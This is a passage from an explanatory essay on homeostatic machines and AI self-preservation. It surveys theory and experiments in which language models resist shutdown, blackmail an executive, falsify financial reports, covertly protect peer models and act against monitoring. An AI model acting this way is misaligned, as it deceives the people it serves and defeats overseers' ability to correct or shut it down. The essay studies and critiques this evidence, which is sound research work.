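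The neuroscientist Anil Seth holds a less absolute version of this view. Bekkers and Ciaunica count him as an ally because he ties consciousness to the precarious metabolism of living things. But Solms and colleagues quote a forthcoming paper in which Seth allows that robots with bodies might need energy and need to maintain their structure, and that this could give them "real though non-biological forms of homeostasis and allostasis (but not autopoiesis)". (Allostasis means adjusting the body before needs arise.) According to Solms and colleagues, he accepts that such robots would be artificially alive and have real artificial consciousness.

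If Solms and colleagues report Seth correctly, he thinks a machine could have something at stake without making its own parts, and Bekkers and Ciaunica would have to disagree. Solms and colleagues have an interest in reading Seth this way, because they are trying to build an artificial agent that feels. The words they quote are also about robots with physical bodies, while their own agent has to meet its needs in a virtual world. A simulated energy shortage is not obviously the kind of requirement Seth had in mind.

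None of this gives today's data centres an interest of their own in staying in operation. A server uses energy, but it doesn't rebuild its chips from what it takes in, and the building does most of the regulation that keeps it cool. If welfare depends on metabolism, a language model has no welfare interest in electricity, but this argument won't persuade anyone who thinks the right kind of computation is enough for welfare.

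### Harm without a stake

On the strictest view, nothing can matter to a being without a metabolism. If that is right, a delivery robot has no welfare interest in reaching its charger, but it would still delay an ambulance if it blocked one on the way there.

Marshall accepts this, as do Bekkers and Ciaunica. Marshall ends his article by warning that resistance to shutdown can be dangerous even though it doesn't demonstrate a wish to survive. Bekkers and Ciaunica think the probability that AI is conscious is about zero and reject concern for its welfare. But they say their view makes the risk to people more serious, because a superintelligent machine without a living body would be a powerful agent free of the ethical constraints that come from shared vulnerability.

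That last claim may overstate how much good vulnerability does. Foxes eat rabbits though both are mortal, and people who know hunger and pain have often treated each other terribly. Feelings can make a creature either less dangerous or more dangerous. A drowning swimmer may panic and push a rescuer under, making rescue less likely for both of them. A robot with a purely instrumental interest in staying afloat would have no reason to hinder its own rescue this way. It would cling to the rescuer for as long as that helped it deliver its parcels, but its goal alone would give it no reason to care what happened to the rescuer afterwards.

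People can also remove an instrumental interest in ways that don't work on a drive. If they finish the job, supply a spare robot or shorten the deadline, the machine no longer has a reason to hold on to the charger, whereas a hungry person stays hungry even if someone else eats in their place.

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, worries about the opposite case, a machine that has a stake in its own survival, as living things do, but very little intelligence. He agrees that survival is an intrinsic goal for organisms and that present machines only pursue goals given to them from outside. But bacteria do enormous harm without thinking, and he fears that engineers could create machines that seek out energy, reproduce, and spread like an invasive species long before anyone builds a superintelligence. He proposes engineering standards that would ban machines from harvesting energy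 directly from their environment, along with audits for unexplained energy use in digital systems. Taken literally, the ban would cover a harmless solar-powered weather station. Gathering energy becomes worrying when a machine can also build more machines, and the Columbia robots show that machines are still a long way from doing that.

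## What happens if a machine is built with bodily needs of its own?

Hossaini's proposed standards would keep engineers from building machines that look after themselves, but the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio want engineers to try building such robots, with bodies that can be harmed. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they start from the usual definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and ask whose goals these are. A delivery robot's goal comes from its owner. Man and Damasio argue that in an unpredictable world, an intelligent agent should also have its own overarching goal of preserving itself.

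Omohundro expected self-preservation to arise as a by-product of other goals. Man and Damasio, who cite his paper on AI drives, would build it in deliberately because they think it could lead a machine to care about what it does.

Man and Damasio model such machines on the living body. They describe feelings as a mental expression of the state of life in the body, which helps an animal regulate its behaviour. A robot that had to keep its own charge, temperature and structure within safe limits would have a similar way to judge its actions. It would need detailed information about its condition before that condition could guide what it does, so Man and Damasio would build it from soft materials, drawing on recent work on electronic skins that detect damage and circuits that heal themselves.

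They expect such a robot to have "equivalents to feeling". In a passage that Nerdist quotes from their conclusion, they suggest that robots might benefit from "acting as if they have feeling" even without inner experience in the human sense. This leaves open the possibility that a regulated body would make a robot more adaptable without making anything matter to it.

Some evidence suggests that vulnerability can help a machine learn. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a neural network whose classifications affected its own computing machinery, so its mistakes had consequences for the network itself. They tested it on data whose labels changed over time, as if pictures it had learned to call "shoe" were now labelled "shirt". The vulnerable network adapted better, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. A network could get this learning benefit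 whether or not it cared about its mistakes.

### Turning a need into a reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn more reward. A programmer normally decides what earns reward. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposes a theory of animal behaviour in which reward comes from the state of the body.

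Each internal variable *h*, such as stored energy or temperature, has a *set point* *h*\*, its ideal value. The *drive* *D* measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

When *n* and *m* are both 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose a robot's energy is 40 units below its set point and its temperature is 30 units above, on a common scale. Its drive is √(40² + 30²) = 50. If it recharges fully, only the temperature gap remains, so the drive falls to 30 and the robot receives a reward of 20. If it then charges 10 units past the set point, the drive rises to √(10² + 30²), or about 31.6, and the robot receives a punishment of about 1.6. Charging 40 units past the set point would bring the drive back to 50 and cancel the reward.

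Charging also rewards the hot robot less than it would a cool one. With no temperature gap, the same recharge would lower the drive from 40 to 0 and give a reward of 40. Keramati and Gutkin count this as a strength of the theory, since a pressing need of one kind makes animals less responsive to rewards of another kind. Food is also worth more to a hungrier animal, and to capture this they make *n* larger than *m*. If *n* is 4, *m* is 2 and energy is the only need, the drive is the square of the gap. Reducing the gap from 40 to 30 then gives a reward of 700, while reducing it from 10 to 0 gives 100.

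Omohundro's chess robot could always use more electricity, but a robot built with bodily needs has an ideal charge level, and charging past it leaves the robot worse off. Such a robot might still stockpile spare batteries if it expected a shortage.

Such an agent can learn to act before it is in need. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, researchers gave animals a daily signal followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The animals cooled markedly on the first day, but the cooling gradually disappeared over eight days because they learned to warm themselves at the signal. When the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents that earned reward only by reducing their drive learned the same response.

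The theory requires agents to value early rewards more than late ones. Suppose a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. A robot that lowers its drive from 50 to 0 at once earns 50. A robot that first lets its drive climb to 90 loses 40 and then earns 90, which the delay reduces to 81, for a total of 41. Without the discount, both would earn 50, and neither would have a reason to avoid dangerous extremes along the way. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points, with deviations in the near future counting for more.

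### Would a self-regulating robot resist being switched off?

A robot that is rewarded for keeping its battery near a set point does not necessarily have a reason to protect its own existence. Suppose that switching it off simply ends its rewards and punishments. If the robot is already at its set points, its drive (how far it is from them) can only rise and come back down, so its total future reward can't exceed zero. For example, if the delay discounts the later reward by 10%, a rise in drive to 10 brings a punishment of 10, and the return to 0 brings a reward worth only 9. Being switched off gives a total of zero, so the robot has no reason to resist it.

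A robot with a drive of 50, however, could earn up to 50 by recharging and cooling down, and would earn nothing if someone switched it off first. Under this formula, a robot has the most reason to resist being switched off when its needs are greatest, provided it can still meet them. If its drive could only increase, it would do better switched off.

Designers can change this by counting "off" as a large deviation or by rewarding the robot for every moment it stays on. Man and Damasio's goal of self-preservation would need such a change, but an engineer could leave it out and still have a robot that kept itself charged.

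### When do needy machines help one another?

Brown capuchin monkeys separated by mesh will share food when only one of them can reach it. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) simulated this situation to test when self-regulating agents would do the same. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) extended the work.

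In the simplest version, one agent (the Possessor) has food, and the other (the Partner) has none and can't act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy has a one-in-ten chance of dropping to low, where it stays until the agent eats. The Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner at every step. The run ends when either agent has had low energy for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps.

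The Possessor's drive is about 3 when its energy is low and close to 0 when it is high. In some versions Yoshida and Man added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

Feeding a hungry Partner then lowers the Possessor's drive by about 1.5, compared with about 2.9 when a hungry Possessor eats. Yoshida and Man call this coupling "affective empathy". They call the Possessor's ability to observe the Partner's energy "cognitive empathy". They trained agents with neither form of empathy, with each alone and with both.

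The agents also played in two larger worlds. One was a corridor of five squares, with food at one end and the Partner trapped at the other, so the Possessor had to carry food to the Partner. The other was an open field where both agents could move, collect food and share it. If an agent in the field ran very low on energy or had an accident, it couldn't move again until its partner fed it.

In all three worlds, agents reliably helped their partners only when their needs were coupled. In the field, for example, one agent fetched a food pellet for a stranded partner, which could then move again. Agents that could see a partner's need but whose own needs were unaffected by it let the partner starve.

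In these experiments the simulation gave agents direct access to each other's energy levels. Yoshida and Man then made the food-sharing game and the corridor harder by turning each agent's energy into a pattern of five numbers, a sort of facial expression. The Possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, and applied the same method to the Partner's. The table combines behaviour in the original food-sharing game with average run lengths from the harder corridor.

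| Version | Observes Partner's state | Partner's state affects its drive | Food-sharing game | Steps survived in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food | Not in this comparison |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed food | 342–356 |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, without knowing when the Partner needed it | 2,147 |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food more selectively, when the Partner was low | 2,625–2,812 |

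An agent in the corridor that started at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the Partner in the cognitive version probably got almost no food. Yoshida and Man were surprised that coupled agents did fairly well even with an untrained, random method of reading expressions, surviving about 1,100 to 1,600 steps on average.

Yoshida and Man wrote the coupling into the formula, so the agents didn't develop it through experience. They concluded in 2024 that helping seems to require some motivation beyond an agent's own homeostasis. The weight they chose also favours the helper. In the corridor, where the drive is the squared energy gap, an agent dividing scarce food would do best by keeping its own gap half the size of its Partner's, if carrying the food took no time.

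The experiments are weaker evidence that self-interest can never produce helping, since the uncoupled agents had little to gain by it. If the Partner starved, the Possessor's run ended too, but a well-fed agent loses nothing when a run ends, just as a robot at its set points loses nothing when it is switched off. In the field, the chance of being rescued in return was worth almost nothing to an agent, because each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps and a reward lost 1% of its value with each step of delay. Rescuing a partner also exposed the rescuer to accidents again, since they happened only while both agents could move.

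### From vulnerability to care

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and colleagues (2025) argue that agents could come to care for others without anyone building that care into their drives. They begin with an agent that is part of the world it acts on, so events can damage its sensors, its motors or the program that chooses its actions. It is also mortal, meaning that it drifts towards states from which it can't recover unless it regulates itself to avoid them.

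They argue that the best way to do this over a long period is to keep many options open. They use the term *empowerment* for an agent's capacity to influence which of many possible futures comes about, a capacity it loses if it is destroyed. Other agents can add to an agent's options by sharing information and resources, or reduce them by competing, so an agent that depends on others has a reason to keep those others able to act.

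So far this gives the agent only an instrumental interest in other people. A delivery robot that needs a mechanic has a reason to want the mechanic healthy, but it loses that reason once a machine can do the repairs. Christov-Moore and colleagues therefore add that an agent made of imperfectly reliable parts has no sharp boundary, and that its model of itself can grow to include others whose behaviour is predictable and well coordinated with its own. They call this a "slippery slope" from coordination to care.

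The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a robot would come to treat the people it coordinates with as part of itself. People do identify with those who move in time with them, as rowers in a crew might, but a robot can predict and coordinate with a conveyor belt too. The account also barely covers people who are unreliable or who want something different from the robot. For example, a robot is unlikely to count an operator who unexpectedly reaches for the off switch as part of itself. Even if a robot did treat someone as part of itself, it might look after them as it looks after its arm, with no regard for what they wanted.

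Christov-Moore and colleagues cite Yoshida and Man's experiments as the evidence most relevant to care. All the agents in those experiments had needs and could starve, but only the coupled agents, whose drive included another's distress, helped. The results support the claim that agents with such a drive will help, but not that vulnerable agents will develop such a drive. The second claim remains untested because the uncoupled agents had so little reason to value one another's survival.

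In another example, a simulated agent with a pet tries to keep its own future actions and states as varied as possible. It gives up some of its freedom of action to let the pet move around more, though nobody gave it the goal of helping. It does this when the pet's states are part of what it represents, because the pet's movements then add to the variety it is trying to maximise. An agent that treated a person the same way would have a reason to let them out of a locked room, but also a reason to keep them from settling down in one place.

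Concern for people is harder still because robots and people have different bodies. Yoshida and Man's agents could read one another's expressions because the same rule produced them. A robot can't work out what thirst does to a person's face from what a low battery does to its own motors. It could learn this from examples of people, but so could a robot without bodily needs. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues nevertheless propose extending the idea to models that handle text, images and video. They suggest that safety could emerge if such models were sensitive to the same kinds of internal states that people regulate, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet given these models internal bodies in the biological sense.

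Having something at stake also doesn't determine what an agent will value. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) lists bodily regulation, continuity over time and a model of itself among the conditions for an artificial agent to have a character of its own, but points out that a machine could meet all these conditions and still organise itself around indefensible ends.

Christov-Moore and colleagues give another reason to expect mortal agents to be safer. An agent that has learned from experience that smashing a jar is harder to undo than opening it should be cautious about drastic acts. This seems plausible for harm to things the agent depends on. But its own permanent shutdown is the clearest example of something it can't undo, and an agent that maximises its options has a built-in reason to avoid that. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that a machine with a motive to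 persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share priorities with people. They offer no experiment that compares the two kinds of agent.

### An agent with three competing needs

A single number for drive can hide a fatal problem. Suppose the robot with gaps of 40 in energy and 30 in temperature recharges fully, but the charger heats it until its temperature gap is 45. Its drive falls from 50 to 45, so it receives a reward of 5 even if its circuits fail at that temperature. Solms and colleagues object to adding up needs for this reason, and have built an agent that keeps them separate.

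Their agent moves around a very simple virtual world and must meet three competing needs to stay "alive". It has no language, so nobody can ask it how it feels. At each moment it works out which need is most urgent, given the others and the opportunities nearby, and chooses a plan for meeting it. It tracks how confident it is that the plan is working and changes course if the results are worse than expected. Meanwhile, it handles its other needs with fixed routines. It ultimately compares plans on one scale, but it calculates that scale from a model in which every need has to be met.

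The agent also has no direct access to its own body. A single program simulates both the body and the world. It sends the agent a limited set of signals, and the agent sends back only its actions. The agent has to infer what it needs from those signals, so it can be wrong.

Solms and colleagues turned to animal research for a test of feeling. At a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, experts on animal and artificial consciousness informally voted on the most convincing single test. They chose one in which an animal learns to prefer a place where it has received something pleasurable but useless to its body, such as cocaine. Zebrafish pass this test. They did not evolve to seek cocaine, so the obvious explanation is that they like how it feels.

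Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would also pass if it encountered signals that used to mean it was satisfying a need but no longer did. It would mistakenly infer that the need was being met and keep returning until the unmet need grew too large to miss. They report no measurements of this behavior, and they don't think passing would prove much, because a machine with a faulty sensor and no feelings could also pass.

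They argue that such an agent "may plausibly be said to feel something" because of how it works. Its states are good or bad from its own point of view, they differ in kind from one need to another, and only the most pressing need guides its choices. In their view, a feeling is a state that works this way.

But a satellite navigation system also estimates its position from limited signals and can report the wrong position with high confidence, and few people would say it has a point of view. Solms and colleagues would answer that a satnav has no needs. That is a fair distinction, but a programmer could give it three variables to keep within limits, and it isn't clear why that would make it feel anything. Solms and colleagues argue that this kind of processing couldn't happen without feeling, but the agent's behaviour gives a reader who doubts that no reason to accept it. The agent's survival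 is also strange, because the researchers can start the same program again after it "dies".

### The case against building them

If Solms and colleagues are right, their method carries a moral risk, because a machine with feelings about its needs would suffer when it couldn't meet them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has warned about artificial suffering. Reinforcement learning increases the risk because agents learn what to avoid by failing. Training in Yoshida and Man's open field took 20 million steps, and early on the agents had learned little about how to feed themselves. There is no good reason to think networks that small suffer, but researchers who hope to create feeling can't dismiss the possibility as easily. People can also copy a program, so one badly chosen set point could cause the same distress in thousands of machines.

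A machine that could suffer would also have a welfare interest in its power supply. The more fully Man and Damasio's idea succeeded, the stronger the machine's claim would be to resources that people also need.

Lim and Yalçin study robots that respond to people's emotions, and Lim has built a robot with a basic version of bodily feeling. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), they ask whether giving a robot the capacity for pain would amount to inflicting pain on it. They also fear that a robot driven to reduce its own pain would have a survival instinct and might try to get rid of whatever was causing the pain, including the people who had come to it for empathy.

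Their worry applies to coupled agents too. If a person's distress raises a robot's drive, the robot can lower it by helping, but it could also lower it by walking away, looking away from the person's face or making the person hide their distress. Yoshida and Man's Possessor had none of these other options. Feeding the Partner was the only action that lowered the part of its drive that came from the Partner, so the experiments can't show what a coupled agent would do if it had an easier way to lower its drive.

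Sam Mao of New York University would remove the preference for survival altogether. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, treats self-preservation as the root of the danger from advanced AI. Most work on *corrigibility*, meaning a machine's willingness to accept correction, tries to make the machine defer to people whatever else it wants. Mao's machine would have no wish to continue that people had to overrule. Mao's definition compares two worlds that are identical except for whether the machine is running. The machine is indifferent to its own existence if the difference in how much it values them exactly equals the difference in how well they achieve its goal:

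U(running) − U(not running) = G(running) − G(not running)

Mao accepts that an indifferent machine may act to keep running when that serves its goal. For example, a delivery robot might do this if it has many parcels left to deliver. The definition therefore rules out survival as a final goal but still allows the instrumental interest in survival that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

To deal with that, Mao proposes a further constraint that stops the machine, when it plans how to reach its goal, from treating its own existence as something it can change. A delivery robot under this constraint could hardly reason that it should charge because a flat battery would stop the deliveries. It would need a built-in charging rule, like a robot vacuum's, and might not prepare for a danger that the rule didn't cover.

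Mao's evidence so far comes from scoring 600 texts from six language models for signs of indifference to ending. Further training on 500 synthetic examples shifted all five measures in the intended direction. But a model can write calmly about its own end without being disposed to accept it. Mao recognises this problem and uses the term "suppressed teleological frustration" for a system that has learned to hide a preference for continuing instead of losing it. Mao hasn't tested whether the retrained model would behave differently when someone tried to shut it down.

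Mao's proposal is incompatible with Man and Damasio's goal of self-preservation, but it doesn't rule out every kind of bodily need. A robot with Keramati and Gutkin's reward could keep its battery near a set point without reasoning about its own existence. If being off counted as neither a gain nor a loss, the robot would have no reason to resist being switched off once it was charged and cool. Operators would have to be more careful when its battery was low.

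## What do present AI systems do when their own operation is threatened?

Yoshida and Man's agents maintained their energy because their reward depended on it. Developers don't train language models that way, but a language model can control an agent or a robot that runs out of power. Researchers have observed what several models do when that happens. In other tests, a model receives information that somebody is about to switch it off or replace it.

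### Agents that run out of energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes the test closest to hunger, a simulation in which eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google controlled agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay where it is. Stepping onto food gives it 50 units, and it dies if its energy falls below zero. It can also give energy to a neighbour, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to create another agent. The prompt contained these rules but no goal. When food was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared energy without anyone asking them to.

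In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 17%. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, so killing its neighbour could give it at most about 20 more. But the agents saw only nearby squares and couldn't know that the grid had no food.

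The researchers then added one sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's aggression in the original version may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct. The result fits equally well with the possibility that the model was continuing a survival story, because a prompt about starving and killing resembles the opening of one. Every rate is also a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. With so few trials, a split as uneven as five attacks in one condition and one in the other would occur about 8% of the time even if the extra sentence made no difference.

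Another test put a task in conflict with survival. The agents had 20 steps to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. With a safe route, seven of the eight models always complied, and GPT-4o-mini did so half the time. In a second version, the route crossed poison, and the prompt warned the agents that stepping on it would soon kill them. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in a third of these trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in 83%, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Turning back may not be disobedience, since an agent that dies on the way collects no treasure.

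The models' behavior looks more like separate reactions to two situations than a general survival instinct that is stronger in some models than in others. If they had such an instinct, the models that killed for energy should also have avoided the poison. GPT-4o did both, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and always walked into the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away energy it needed and mostly refused to cross the poison.

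### A robot that could not recharge

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs, has seen something similar with a real battery. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had language models control a small wheeled robot and run errands such as delivering butter. During early development, the charging dock malfunctioned while Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling the robot and the battery was running down.

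The model kept receiving the same instruction to redock. After the first failures, it suggested that somebody check the dock and move the robot closer. After about twenty failures, it was writing pages of mock error messages, notes from a therapy session for a robot with "docking anxiety", and a musical. It also wrote that the system had achieved consciousness, and it quoted HAL 9000's refusal to obey an astronaut.

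None of this would have helped the robot to charge. A language model continues the text in front of it, and by then that text probably included many of the model's own jokes. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt, but it produced nothing close to the earlier monologue.

The incident prompted the team to run a deliberate test. They led models to believe that the battery was low and the charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in return for a picture of a confidential document on an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, though it may not have understood that the document was confidential. GPT-5 wouldn't share the picture but gave the laptop's location. Sharrock and colleagues report single examples and no comparison with a fully charged robot, so we can't tell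 whether the low battery made any difference.

### Blackmail and false accounts

In most tests, the model faces replacement or shutdown by people, not a loss of power. The best known is Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" study of June 2025. According to Chin, it covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each had an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. In one version, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down later that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Across the study's scenarios, most of the models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar. Telling them not to blackmail anyone or leak information made this less common but didn't end it.

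Anthropic's researchers had deliberately removed the less harmful options an employee in this position would have, such as appealing to another manager or looking for a compromise, so the model had to choose between doing harm and failing at its goal. The study is therefore good evidence that models will sometimes choose harm when they have no other way to succeed, but it is little help in estimating how often that would happen in ordinary work. The researchers said they had not seen such behaviour in real use.

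Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, used a more ordinary threat. They had four models report a company's results to its board each year, and warned them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. In two profitable years, every report was accurate. In the third year of losses, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each reported a false profit in four runs out of five, and Qwen3-235B did so in two. But losses were unwelcome news for the board as well as a threat to the model's job. A model might therefore falsify the accounts to please its employer, without caring about dismissal, and comparing profitable years with loss-making ones can't rule this out.

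### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has run a simpler test. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls the latest version the most comprehensive assessment of its kind. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

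Thorstad reports that an instruction to allow shutdown lowered the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and saying that shutdown took priority over literally everything else lowered it to 2%. Chin reports a much higher rate, about 90%, for Grok 4 under strengthened instructions from October 2025. Chin's and Thorstad's figures can't describe the same condition, and Thorstad's are easier to interpret because he sets out the wording at each step.

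Google DeepMind's interpretability team reran the test in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. All three models stopped resisting once the instructions said that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply. According to Thorstad, they also stopped resisting when the team told them they were being shut down because they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

Thorstad's conclusion that the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen is fair for the runs in which the researchers told models to comply. Without that instruction, which a real operator might not think to include, the three most capable models resisted nearly every time. His stronger point is that nothing serious was at stake in a maths quiz, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model would resist if its actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

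In December 2025, Palisade moved the test from a simulated computer to a physical robot. Chin reports that the robot also sometimes resisted shutdown and that, as before, instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

### Models that protect other models

In 2026, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that models also act to keep *other* models running. They studied eight, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Kahn (2026) describes the set-up in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. The model works for a fictional company, where it assesses another model or manages that model's files. If it does the job faithfully, the company will shut the other model down. The prompt does not mention preventing the shutdown. The model only learns how the two got on in the past, from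 documents it reads during the task.

Every model tested protected its peer at least some of the time. When Gemini 3 Flash had worked well with a peer, it acted to prevent that peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials. Models also protected uncooperative peers, though less often. Most models acted covertly, but Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to do the work, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal.

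Self-preservation doesn't explain why the model protected its peer. Its own operation wasn't in danger, and neglecting its duties could only make the company less pleased with it. The usual instrumental argument doesn't explain it either, because the model was assigned to assess its peer or manage files, and protecting the peer meant doing that job badly.

One explanation the researchers offer is that models learn from safety training to avoid harming others and extend that lesson to other programs. Claude Haiku 4.5's objections sound consistent with this explanation. Kahn adds that Anthropic, in its written principles for Claude, promises to try to preserve the weights of retired models, which might suggest to Claude that deletion is serious. Dawn Song, who led the study, told him that her team doesn't know the cause. They also hadn't tested whether a model would try as hard to save a human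 colleague from being fired. If it did, loyalty to machines would be an unlikely motive.

Having a peer also changed how models responded to their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro resisted its own shutdown in 31% of trials when a peer was present and in 1% when it was alone. If it had a strong interest in its own survival, it should have resisted more often when alone. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were gone, its peer would "lose its partner".

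### Finishing the task

If the theoretical argument for self-preservation is right, a model will resist shutdown when shutdown would stop it from reaching a goal. Several results fit this prediction. In 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it discover that its developers planned to replace it. Chin reports that o1 acted against the system monitoring it in about 5% of tests, and in under 1% without the strong wording. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that much of the earlier blackmail and sabotage came from prompts that stressed how important the goal was. Without that language, the risk dropped to almost nothing, and businesses hardly ever use such language in their prompts.

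Training may also contribute. Palisade's researchers suggest that when developers reward models for correct answers in mathematics and coding, the models learn to work around obstacles, and a shutdown in the middle of a maths quiz is one such obstacle. A model can also do serious damage for reasons unrelated to its survival. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer in their evaluation worked.

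But wanting to finish the task can't explain why models protected their peers. It also doesn't easily explain why most models still resorted to blackmail in a variant of the email test where Anthropic gave them no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have the same priorities. Anthropic's researchers suspected several causes, including faulty reasoning about the company's interests, distrust of the scenario and perhaps some desire to continue.

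### Unclear instructions

In its basic test, Palisade gives a model a task and warns it that it will be shut down, without telling it which matters more. DeepMind's result is strong evidence that this ambiguity caused much of the resistance to shutdown, at least in the three models DeepMind tested. When DeepMind removed the conflict by asking the models to shut down only after finishing the problems, they complied every time.

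This explanation overlaps with the previous one. When it is unclear which instruction comes first, a model still has to follow one of them, and o3 usually continued with the maths. If it complies once the order is clear, the order may have outweighed whatever led it to stay on, rather than removed it. Such compliance is reassuring where operators can foresee a conflict and write an instruction for it, but they can't foresee every conflict.

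Grok 4's behavior is also hard to explain by ambiguous instructions. It resisted shutdown in 72% of runs after the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown, which is a fairly clear instruction. Blackmail is even harder to explain this way, because no reasonable reading of an ordinary business task includes it.

### Imitating people and stories

When Claude Sonnet 3.5 quoted HAL while controlling a robot with a failing battery, it was plainly drawing on a story in its training data. Imitation could also explain why one sentence about a game changed GPT-4o's behaviour so much.

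In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues gave 20 models 1,000 dilemmas, each with an ethical option that could lead to the model's shutdown and a harmful one that would keep it running. Every model had to write two thoughts, one for the user to see and a hidden one to guide what it really did. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its visible thoughts and 92.7% of its hidden ones. Claude Opus 4.1 chose it in 1.5% of visible thoughts and 2.9% of hidden ones, and refused about a third of the dilemmas. Lu and colleagues treat the hidden thought as evidence of what the model would actually do. But asking for a secret thought as well as a public one is close to asking for a two-faced character, so the experiment may have accidentally led some models to imitate one.

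More direct evidence comes from changing a model's training data. In a follow-up study of May 2026, according to Chin, Anthropic trained Claude on examples of AI safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI. The blackmail rate in its test fell from 65% to 19%, and more recent Claude models are at or close to zero. This suggests that stories can shape the behaviour, but the training also included principles, and reducing blackmail this way doesn't prove what caused it.

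Chin expects the same underlying motive to reappear in other forms, and cites four kinds of misconduct that Anthropic still found, including tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. But helping a user commit fraud does nothing to keep a model running, so these look like separate faults.

### A stable preference for continuing

If a model really preferred to go on existing, we would expect it to resist shutdown in many different situations, and most of all when the shutdown was permanent. The evidence on permanent shutdown conflicts. Palisade found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, but the models in DeepMind's test complied even after learning that they would be wiped.

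*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models for such a preference by checking whether they contradicted themselves. Each model saw the test scores of two AI systems, one already in use and a possible replacement that scored slightly better on average. The model judged the same pair twice, once in the role of each system. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of pairs for which a model both recommended keeping the current system when in that system's role and recommended switching when in the replacement's role.

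Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored whichever system it was assigned to play, old or new, in 3.5% of cases, compared with 20.3% for GPT-5.1-Chat, 61.3% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. A model that answered at random would do so 25% of the time, but it would contradict itself in the opposite direction just as often, which Migliarini and colleagues report was extremely rare. Models objected to the risks and costs of switching when playing the old system, but dismissed the same costs when playing the new one.

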